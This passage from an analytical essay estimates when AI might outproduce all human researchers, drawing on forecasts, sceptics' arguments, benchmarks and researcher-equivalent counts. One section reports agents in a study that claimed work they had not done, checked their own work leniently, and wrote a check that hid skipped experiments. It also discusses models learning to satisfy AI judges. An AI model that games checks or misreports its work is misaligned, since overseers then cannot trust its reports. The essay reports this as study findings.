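- **Shared experience.** Copies can exchange full records of what they did. If they are similar enough, they can also pool the numerical adjustments that each makes as it learns.
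- **Independence from particular hardware.** An AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer, or run across several.

These advantages multiply, so a copy that worked at ten times human speed for all 168 hours of the week would put in as much working time as 42 people with 40-hour weeks. Fewer than 300,000 such copies would match the hours of all 12 million researchers. Copies could also learn more from one another's mistakes than human researchers do, because every copy could have the records of all failed reactions, including those in other laboratories that a chemist rarely hears about.

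Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion in a decade, more than the human population. They also consider a slower case, in which the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold a year. A company running a million copies could then run 12 million on the same budget about 22 months later. They warn that companies may use much of the extra compute to develop AI instead of running it.

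Large numbers would help less if the copies thought too alike. Human researchers have different training, hunches and obsessions, so some of them pursue ideas that most of their colleagues dismiss. A million copies of one model might all dismiss the same good idea, or all do the same experiment, which would make Trammell's problem of duplicated research worse. Developers could train copies as different specialists, but the copies would then have less experience in common. Genewein and colleagues also caution that an AI can't always learn to make good decisions from records of what another AI did.

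### What company leaders have said

Two heads of AI companies have gone further than Patel and compared AI with all of humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that by the end of 2028 "more of the world's intellectual capacity" could be "inside of data centers than outside of them" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The Core (2026) quotes the same prediction with the condition "If we are right". In *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), Deepali reports that he also expected future systems to be able to outperform leading research scientists, but called the timing uncertain.

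Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, made a similar prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports him saying that "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively", probably by 2030 or 2031. The World Economic Forum's own summary (2026) gives only 2030. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, which leaves three to five years between AI surpassing one person and surpassing everyone combined. That July, he still predicted that AI may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

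Both predictions are closest to the AI-alone comparison, because they compare what machines have with what people have. Altman's remark about leading research scientists does not imply any of the three comparisons, because it is about individuals. Neither does his statement, quoted by Axios, that "We are now, like, in the singularity", which is about AI speeding up its own development.

Even the two collective predictions are about ability rather than output, and companies could use most of the capacity in data centres for things other than research. But Altman and Musk compared AI with a much larger group of people than the threshold requires. Researchers are only about 0.15% of the world's population, so AI with a small fraction of humanity's total capacity might pass them if companies devoted it to research. Both predictions are hard to check because "intellectual capacity" and "smarter"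 have no agreed unit. Both men also run companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

By 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If companies kept to such limits, they might automate AI research but still take much longer to build AI that was expert in every field.

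## The view that the threshold is distant

People who think the threshold is distant often agree that AI will keep improving quickly, but they doubt that better AI will lead to scientific progress, or to still better AI, as fast as Patel expects. Some point to slow institutions, such as hospitals and regulators. Others expect diminishing returns in AI research, or think AI will produce many papers without adding much knowledge.

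Some of these arguments are about what AI can do, and others are about how soon its work will have visible results. Suppose an AI designed an effective drug for Alzheimer's disease tomorrow. Trials might take years to show that the drug worked, and many patients would wait even longer for a doctor to prescribe it. Someone who predicts few new treatments by 2035 could therefore still believe that AI will soon be better than every human pharmacologist.

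### Institutions that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, concede a lot about AI's capabilities. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They used the word "normal" to object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They didn't mean that its effects would be small, since they also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

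Kapoor and colleagues still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI takes effect. Their 2026 essay sorts opinions on a chart with two axes, which are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. They think many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics see the power but ignore the obstacles, which include regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. The critics do so because they concentrate on slowing the technology down. People in the opposite corner of the chart treat today's professions and organisations as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

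Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, the delay depends partly on policy, and a government that reformed its trials would shorten it.

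This argument is mostly about visible effects, but it could also apply to the threshold itself, depending on where research ends. Slow trials would delay the threshold if a discovery counts only once someone has shown that the drug works in people, but not if it counts as soon as AI identifies a promising molecule. Requiring proof in people is closer to how governments count research, since two-thirds of American R&D spending goes to experimental development. Under either definition, a hospital that takes five years to adopt an approved drug delays the benefit to patients but not the threshold.

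Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's ability on tasks with easily checked answers and its ability on long, open-ended ones. In their CRUX project, they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Reviewers reject many human papers too, so it would help to compare the agents' papers with those of junior researchers given the same time and equipment. The result also applies only to the agents tested. Kapoor and colleagues say that agents cannot do such research yet, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

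### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that AI will accelerate its own improvement as much as Patel expects. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that current data suggest this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He grants that AI already helps to improve AI and is superhuman at some narrow tasks, but argues that this may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

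Naam's first reason is that real AI research is harder than the tests suggest. He found that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than he had expected from their scores on coding tests. Newer OpenAI figures are similarly mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

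OpenAI also made a claim that sounds much stronger in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September. It said it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims can be true, because the intern works under human direction and the 46% figure covers only work that agents finished without help. The 46% figure is more relevant to the AI-alone comparison.

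In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) distinguishes activity from useful work. He reports that the average OpenAI researcher's token use had grown 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so they are a rough measure of how much work it does. On these numbers, each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments. The extra AI work may still have been valuable, since the supply of chips may have limited the number of experiments, and agents may have helped researchers choose better ones. But OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

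Training a model for longer, or letting it reason for longer before it answers, brings smaller and smaller gains, so a company needs ever more resources to keep improving its models at the same pace. Ideas also become harder to find. Naam points to a report by Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the present pace of progress. If that is right, AI could do more and more of the research without progress speeding up. AI might then pass humans on the removal comparison, because progress would collapse without it, while an outsider looking only at the pace would see nothing unusual.

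Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, the step in his argument that later evidence has weakened most. He wrote in September 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. There are reasons for caution about that estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it came out. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says that METR also relied on Anthropic's internal index of capability instead of the better-known public one.

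Some sceptics accept that progress has sped up. Smith describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. Their finding fits Naam's argument about diminishing returns better than his argument that nothing has accelerated. A company can make faster progress for a while by spending much more, but it can't keep multiplying its budget forever.

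The figure of five to ten is the least certain part of the case, and Naam calls his own calibration tentative and asks for better data. He draws on a model that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also conclude that the feedback is too weak at present, but by much less. They calculate that, for the feedback to be strong enough, each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, so the feedback would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. They also think it has been getting stronger. A gap of 1.7 times could close much sooner than a gap of ten.

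Feedback below this level can still speed up research. In the model, this is the level at which progress would accelerate even if a company added no staff or chips, and AI companies are adding both. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) likewise argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

Patel's side expects a million copies of an AI to achieve far more than one. In his follow-up, Naam agrees that extra agents get through many problems faster, but he finds that they do much less to help a system solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

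This is a serious objection to the idea that copying alone produces superintelligence, but a weaker one to the aggregate threshold, which concerns total output. If most scientific and engineering progress comes from solving millions of moderately hard problems, such as finding a better coating for a turbine blade, solving a great many of them quickly could be enough to reach the threshold. If progress depends on a few deep ideas, a million agents that all get stuck at the same point would add little. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents, is one apparent counterexample to the objection, although it doesn't show how much worse a small team of agents would have done.

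Naam does not deny that AI could outperform humanity, and he expects it to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Smith, who published the essay and calls himself agnostic about its argument, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. Steady improvement and a growing number of copies could carry AI past the threshold without an explosion. Naam's case is strongest against forecasts that depend on the pace of AI research multiplying within a year or two.

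### More papers without more progress

The remaining argument concerns the effects of scientists using AI inside today's universities and journals. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) name a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers has grown exponentially but progress has not grown with it. They worry that AI will widen this gap by making papers much easier to produce.

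Competition for grants is an example of how a tool could help every scientist without helping science. Requarth (2026) reports in *AI won’t fix a broken system* that about 19% of applications to UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, succeed. Suppose AI let every applicant write twice as many applications in the same time. Each would have to do so to keep up with the others, but the funder would have no more money. The success rate would fall to about 9.5%, reviewers would have twice as much to read, and the country would get no additional research.

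Universities judge researchers by publications and citations, which are easy to count, so researchers benefit from choosing safe projects that reliably produce papers. If AI speeds up those projects, scientists who follow the incentives will do more of them. But other scientists can't read three times as many papers, so good ones become harder to find. AI tools also work best with large data sets, so they may draw researchers away from important questions that have little data.

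There is some evidence for this. Requarth describes an analysis in *Nature* of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who adopt AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics under study shrinks by nearly 5%, and researchers' engagement with one another's work falls by 22%. A separate analysis of more than two million preprints (papers posted before review) linked the use of language models to as many as 60% more manuscripts. Papers with complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but those written with AI are less likely to be, so editors may have lost a quick way to judge quality.

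These figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* notes that *Nature*'s findings are associations. Scientists who were already more productive may have adopted AI sooner. A 5% narrowing is also small, and scientists could cover slightly fewer topics and still learn more in total if AI helped enough with the topics that remained. Neither the range of topics nor the number of citations between papers directly measures progress.

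Faster reading and writing won't speed up research much if the slow step is growing cells or waiting for telescope time. Yet reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. In the study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. The scientists had chosen to use the product, and all three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which sells it.

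Labour saved can be as misleading a measure as papers published. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, describing its protein predictions as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That is more than 80 years of work by all the world's researchers. By that count, AI passed the aggregate threshold some time ago, but nobody thinks AlphaFold gave the world 80 years of scientific progress. Without it, people would have worked out only the structures they most needed and spent the rest of their time on other things.

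If this argument is right, the progress itself might be missing, whereas in the argument about hospitals and regulators it is only slow to appear. In the with-and-without comparison, humans and AI together might achieve little more than humans would have achieved without AI, or even less. But the argument has almost no bearing on the AI-alone comparison, because the problem comes from how people compete for jobs and money. Requarth accepts that AI systems people designed for particular problems have already advanced protein biology and nuclear fusion. He objects to the general use of AI to do more of what scientists were already doing.

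### Replies from those who expect it soon

The most common reply is that AI progress keeps surprising sceptics. Mathematics is the clearest case, because AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. Naam himself acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake. This record is a good reason to doubt claims that a particular task will remain out of reach for decades. It also makes the CRUX result less reassuring, since the next agents may do much better.

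The reply is weaker against people who already expected rapid progress. Proving a famous theorem doesn't shorten clinical trials, and it is little evidence of whether many more papers will contain more knowledge. It also doesn't settle the question of open-ended research, because mathematicians can check a proof far more easily than a funder can judge a new research programme.

Patel gives a better answer to that last point, arguing that methods spread from one subject to another. The methods behind today's reasoning models, for example, began with school mathematics and simple programming problems. He also explains why a reader with an ordinary office job might see so little effect from AI. By his estimate, information technology is about 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. The lack of a visible effect today is therefore weak evidence about what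 AI will be able to do in a few years.

However, AI's gains may not spread to every skill just because they have spread in the past. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other valuable work. They think it might extend to mathematics and programming, where results are also easy to check. In that case, AI could far outdo human researchers in a few fields while contributing little to most others.

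A different reply is that an AI workforce could go around slow institutions. An AI company doesn't need a hospital or a ministry to change before it automates its own research. It owns the computers, can test new methods itself and can use any improvement the same day. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI can lead to better algorithms without first affecting the wider economy. People outside the company might notice little until it had systems far more capable than anything on sale.

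The same reply works quite well against the argument about papers. AI agents don't need tenure, and a company that wants a better battery has no reason to reward them for publishing. It could have them repeat doubtful experiments, record every failure and abandon a topic when it stopped being useful. The present system discourages all of these. But companies have bad incentives too. A company that trained its agents to raise test scores might get higher scores without better science, just as universities that reward publications get more publications.

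An AI workforce could probably do much of the work in software, mathematics and AI research without relying on existing institutions, although Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory limits could slow its use even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining progress were met. A new company staffed mostly by AI might also avoid the habits of an old one. But it would still need volunteers for a drug trial, a permit for a reactor and permission to drill, and the people involved could take as long to agree as they do now.

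## The view that it will be crossed one field at a time

If AI companies can automate software research but still need permission to drill, AI may outproduce all human programmers years before it outproduces all geologists. On this view, each field crosses the threshold on its own date, and any date for science and engineering as a whole depends on how the fields are combined. The view is compatible with both the rapid progress that Patel expects and the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because they would occur in different fields.

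### Cheap checking

The usual explanation for these differences is that some results are harder to check than others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever led to success, needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes AI's gains in coding and mathematics to this method, which suits those fields because a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

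Fast, cheap checking also helps when people use the trained model, because the model can produce many candidates and keep whichever one passes. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If each check costs a cent and takes a second, a success will take about $10 and 17 minutes on average. If each check is a $5,000 mouse study lasting three months, a success will cost about $5 million, and doing the studies one after another would take 250 years.

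Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast. Programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidate solutions have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. A mouse study may fail because the drug doesn't work, the dose was wrong or mice differ from people. AI therefore gets fewer test results in biomedicine and learns less from each one.

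Some research has no decisive test. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* observes that physicists, chemists and biologists typically judge one another's work qualitatively. Single-number measures of progress generally come from problems whose solutions are easy to validate. This biases the evidence, because AI's contribution is easiest to measure in the fields where AI should be strongest.

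### Why some fields have sped up more than others

In its note, METR looked for changes in the pace of public discovery around January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and mathematics had probably sped up, but records for algorithmic efficiency showed no clear change. If the fields where results are easy to check sped up first, optimisation should have been among them, since anyone can time a program or play two chess engines against each other. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle" and suggests four possible reasons for the uneven pattern, all of which may be partly true.

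People may have spent much more on AI for finding vulnerabilities than for other work. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing them. Giving AI the same budget in several fields would test this explanation, because the gap should shrink if spending caused it. There is already a little evidence against it. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek has remarked that people had spent many tokens on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with little result so far.

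Some fields may also be harder for AI, either because developers have trained it less on them or because of the problems themselves. Developers could tell these causes apart by training a model intensively on a neglected field and seeing whether it caught up. The test would need human experts working on the same problems, because an algorithm that people have refined for years may leave little room for anyone to improve it.

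A third possibility is that companies keep their discoveries secret, which seems especially likely for AI algorithms. Auditors with access to a company's records could count its unpublished improvements. METR's later assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which fits this explanation. Anthropic has also limited how much its Fable 5 model will help customers develop frontier language models, which could hold back public discoveries even if no company hid anything.

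Finally, poor data could hide a real acceleration. METR used the publication years of cited papers to infer when people had solved many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, against the advice of the person who maintains the list of problems. More careful dating would help there, but it wouldn't change the chess results. A tester plays every development version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, and the results show no sign of acceleration. Secrecy is also an unlikely explanation, because AI companies have little reason to hide a better chess engine, so the remaining explanations are spending and difficulty.

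If uneven spending explains the gaps between fields, they could close as soon as money moved to the lagging fields. If the explanation is secrecy or bad data, some of the gaps may not exist. Only a lasting difference in difficulty would keep the fields' dates far apart.

### What groups of people can't do

Noah Smith expects AI to help science much more broadly. *A golden age of science is coming* (Smith, 2026) argues that AI can do things human researchers can't, even in groups. Every copy of a model is as able as the first, but a country that wants ten times as many scientists has to recruit people who are less suited to the work. Smith cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research has lowered average researcher ability by 37% to 53%.

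Smith also thinks AI avoids the "burden of knowledge", the decades of training and reading that a person needs to reach the edge of a field. AI can absorb the literature quickly and change subject more easily. A soil chemist and a battery engineer may each have half of an idea and never meet, even if researchers as a group have read everything. If many discoveries depend on combining knowledge from different fields, AI might make some that twice as many human researchers would miss.

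Naam doubts that a million agents can solve harder problems than a few can. Smith's argument doesn't require them to, because they could still work on many different questions at the same time. But extra researchers help less in a field that is short of patients or telescope time, and Smith calls the recent successes he lists "very minor, preliminary efforts". His case is strongest for fields where expert thinking is the scarce resource, and it holds only if AI agents can do research on their own.

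### Tests of open-ended research

Earlier tests suggested that agents were far from outperforming human scientists. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 38.8% on PaperArena, a set of research tasks on which experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. That agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. The leading models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which involves reproducing whole astrophysics papers.

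Newer agents do far better when they have a score to improve. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, describes 100 problems from 23 scientific domains, in which an agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both agents passed the experts within two hours. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) adds that the final scores came from hidden tests, so the agents could not just fit their programs to the answers. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined known methods. The agents were compared with experts' existing solutions, and human experts might also adapt or combine known methods if they had another 12 hours.

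The results are very different when the agent has to write a paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed the projects and listed the conditions each had to meet. All the experiments could run on a computer. About half the projects had no single number to improve, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question. None of the 135 papers the agents wrote met all the conditions, including those by Claude Opus 5.5, which did so well on REE.

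That zero understates how well the agents did. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 papers lacked required files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each project, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 80%. The study's main results include no human group, and a scientist's first attempt might also miss a condition. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and it may have favoured its own work.

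Other failures were more serious. In 68 papers, the judge found claims of work that the agent had not done, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the runs and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then wrote a checking program that used the same schedule, so the program reported that all 41 scheduled runs were complete.

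The evidence from laboratory work is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* mentions failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published figures may miss. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents real laboratory records up to a point where biologists had to choose their next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test has only 20 tasks, and it treats the laboratory's decision as the right one, though another choice might have worked as well.

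Agents may do worse still when experiments are slow. In *SlowLab*, Feng (2026) simulated a year of greenhouse trials that an agent could not undo. Three low-cost models did clearly worse than Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose the next trial. The models planted in two synchronised batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. Stronger models might plan better.

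### Whether skill carries over

AI research includes both kinds of work, so a general lag in judgement could slow the field that Patel expects AI to master first. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, which included tasks that needed judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models missed the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges in which they had to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

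The newest models also fall short of human professionals in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

But models are getting better at work that is hard to check. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 met 67% of the project-specific conditions and its successor, Opus 5.5, met 80%. The share of honesty conditions met rose from 60% to 90%. These gains don't show that skill in mathematics and coding carries over to such work, because the developers may have trained the newer model on research tasks directly. A better test would give one of two identical models extra training in mathematics and code alone, then compare their research.

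Work that can't be checked now may also become checkable. Once scientists have written criteria for a good follow-up paper, an AI judge can grade a thousand attempts, and developers can train a model on the grades. Lee and colleagues hope that developers will use their benchmark this way. However, the model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing good science. If this training works only in subjects where experts have written criteria, AI will still advance field by field, in an order that depends partly on which experts write them.

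### Adding unlike fields together

Even perfect measurements within each field would not settle when AI had passed the threshold. Suppose AI alone produces 5 times as much as humans alone in mathematics and software, half as much in laboratory science and a tenth as much in physical engineering. The overall figure is an average of these ratios, weighted by how much of humanity's progress each field represents, and someone must decide those weights.

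| Mathematics and software | Laboratory science | Physical engineering | AI's total (humans = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.87 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.75 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from mathematics and software to laboratory science turns a clear pass into a clear failure, though AI has done the same work. No choice of weights is neutral. Weighting fields by spending would favour software, which accounts for roughly 30% of American R&D, while weighting them by lives saved would favour medicine and public health.

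Designers of AI tests face the same choice. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) reject weighting industries by their share of the economy and concentrate on fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, biology and finance. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. That approach makes sense for predicting AI companies' revenue but would be an odd way to measure human knowledge.

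Simple addition also lets one field make up for all the others. If mathematics made up 0.5% of human progress, AI that produced 200 times as much mathematics as people do would pass the threshold without doing anything else. Few people would accept that result, partly because the 200th year's worth of theorems is probably less valuable than the first. One alternative is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each field's ratio to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a very low ratio in one field pulls down the total. It suits fields that depend on one another, as when a new turbine needs both better software and a better alloy. On this measure, AI falls short under all three sets of weights, with totals of 0.63, 0.35 and 0.28.

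How long the disagreement lasts depends on whether AI is also improving relative to humans in the slower fields. If AI starts from the last row of the table and its output relative to humans doubles every year in all three fields, it passes the threshold in five months by addition and in 22 months by the geometric mean. The choice of method then hardly matters to someone planning a decade ahead. If relative output doubles every year only in mathematics and software and stays constant in the other two fields, AI passes in seven months by addition and in about 18 years by the geometric mean.

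## Counting AI labour in human researcher-equivalents

One way to avoid weighing theorems against turbines is to count the work that goes into research instead of the results. The usual unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that would replace one full-time human researcher on a stated kind of task. The calculation is a single division:

researcher-equivalents = computing power available for research ÷ computing power that does one researcher's work

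If AI does the work of more than 12 million human researchers, it supplies more research labour than all the world's researchers. Analysts can estimate the available computing power fairly well from chip sales and company statements, but they know much less about how much computing power it takes to do one person's work.

### From chips to workers

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, contains an early version of the count. It quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once, each producing ten words a second. A copy at that speed could equal a fraction of one worker, one or several, depending on how a model's words compare with a person's thoughts.

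Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives several estimates, using figures from 2025, when OpenAI's main model was GPT-5. OpenAI then had computing power equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models. Epoch AI calculated that this could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

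The harder step is converting tokens into human researcher-equivalents. Humans think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same task. In METR's software tests, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a human an hour. An older method doesn't involve tokens and instead divides the computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses.

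| What counts as one worker's day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| A day of computation at the brain's estimated rate | about 100,000 |
| The tokens GPT-5 uses on a day's software tasks | 2.4–24 million |
| Eight hours of human thinking, in tokens | about 80 million |

The highest figure is 800 times the lowest, although all are for the same company at the same time. Epoch AI combined the two token methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

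Epoch AI's estimate covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so Epoch doesn't conclude that OpenAI could have done the jobs of 7 million people. If an AI can't do a task, no amount of computing power equals one researcher, and there is nothing to divide by. A full count would need a separate figure for each kind of work, with millions of researcher-equivalents for debugging programs and perhaps none for choosing which disease to study.

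Later estimates are much larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used expected shipments of memory, which limits chip production, to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models. Working day and night, the agents would match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Between 2% and 9% of the agents could match the hours of every researcher in the world.

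With more efficient models, the same chips could supply as many hours of work as 8 billion workers. A company that switched to these models could therefore multiply its research labour more than tenfold, measured only in hours, even if the models were worse at research. Li and Bye point out that their comparison leaves out the quality of the work and the fact that agents often work much faster than people.

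OpenAI also estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers put in, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). If a day of each counted equally, AI would be supplying three-quarters of the labour. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and a day spent on that may be worth far more than a day of coding.

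Companies know what they spend on AI, but spending is an unreliable substitute for counting researcher-equivalents because AI prices fall quickly. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. World R&D spending is about $1,200 per researcher per working day, so $23,000 would cover about 19 researchers. But according to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the same work might cost only as much as one and a half researchers a year later, though it would be just as useful.

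### How fast the count grows

The case for expecting AI labour to overtake human labour depends more on how fast each is growing than on their current size. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They expect AI research effort to grow about 25-fold a year if current trends continue until it matches human effort. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much.

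The 25-fold annual growth combines a roughly 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power available for running models with a roughly tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the cost estimate by noting that text from GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, while a better model cost about $0.04 less than three years later. They add that improvements made after the main training, such as better use of tools, might raise the total to 75-fold.

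Genewein and colleagues estimate less growth in effective compute than Forethought does, at tenfold, because they use an efficiency factor of 3 instead of 10. Their hardware factor is higher, at 3.75 compared with Forethought's 2.5.

Prices are a poor guide to that efficiency because, as Genewein and colleagues note, they also fall when chips improve and companies compete. If a token becomes cheaper because chips do more work per dollar, multiplying the price fall by the growth in computing power counts the better chips twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support their figure with a rule of thumb that doubling the effective compute used in training very roughly halves the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability. However, a growth rate of 25 depends heavily on that rule.

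Recent hardware figures suggest that tenfold is not too high. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Newer chips also seem to be especially good at running agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Multiplying 4.6 by a threefold gain from algorithms gives about 14.

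Growth could slow later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think effective training compute might rise another ten-million-fold over a decade before power supplies and other limits interfere. That is about fivefold a year, half the rate that both they and Genewein et al. estimate for recent years.

### When the two counts would meet

With a starting number and a growth rate, one can calculate a parity date, when the two labour counts become equal:

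years to parity = log(human researchers ÷ AI researcher-equivalents) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If OpenAI had devoted a tenth of its capacity for running models to research in September 2025, it would have had 700,000 researcher-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate, or about one for every 17 of the 12 million human researchers. The table shows how many months the company's AI would then have taken to match all 12 million. Fourfold growth is Genewein and colleagues' slower case, in which spending on chips stops rising.

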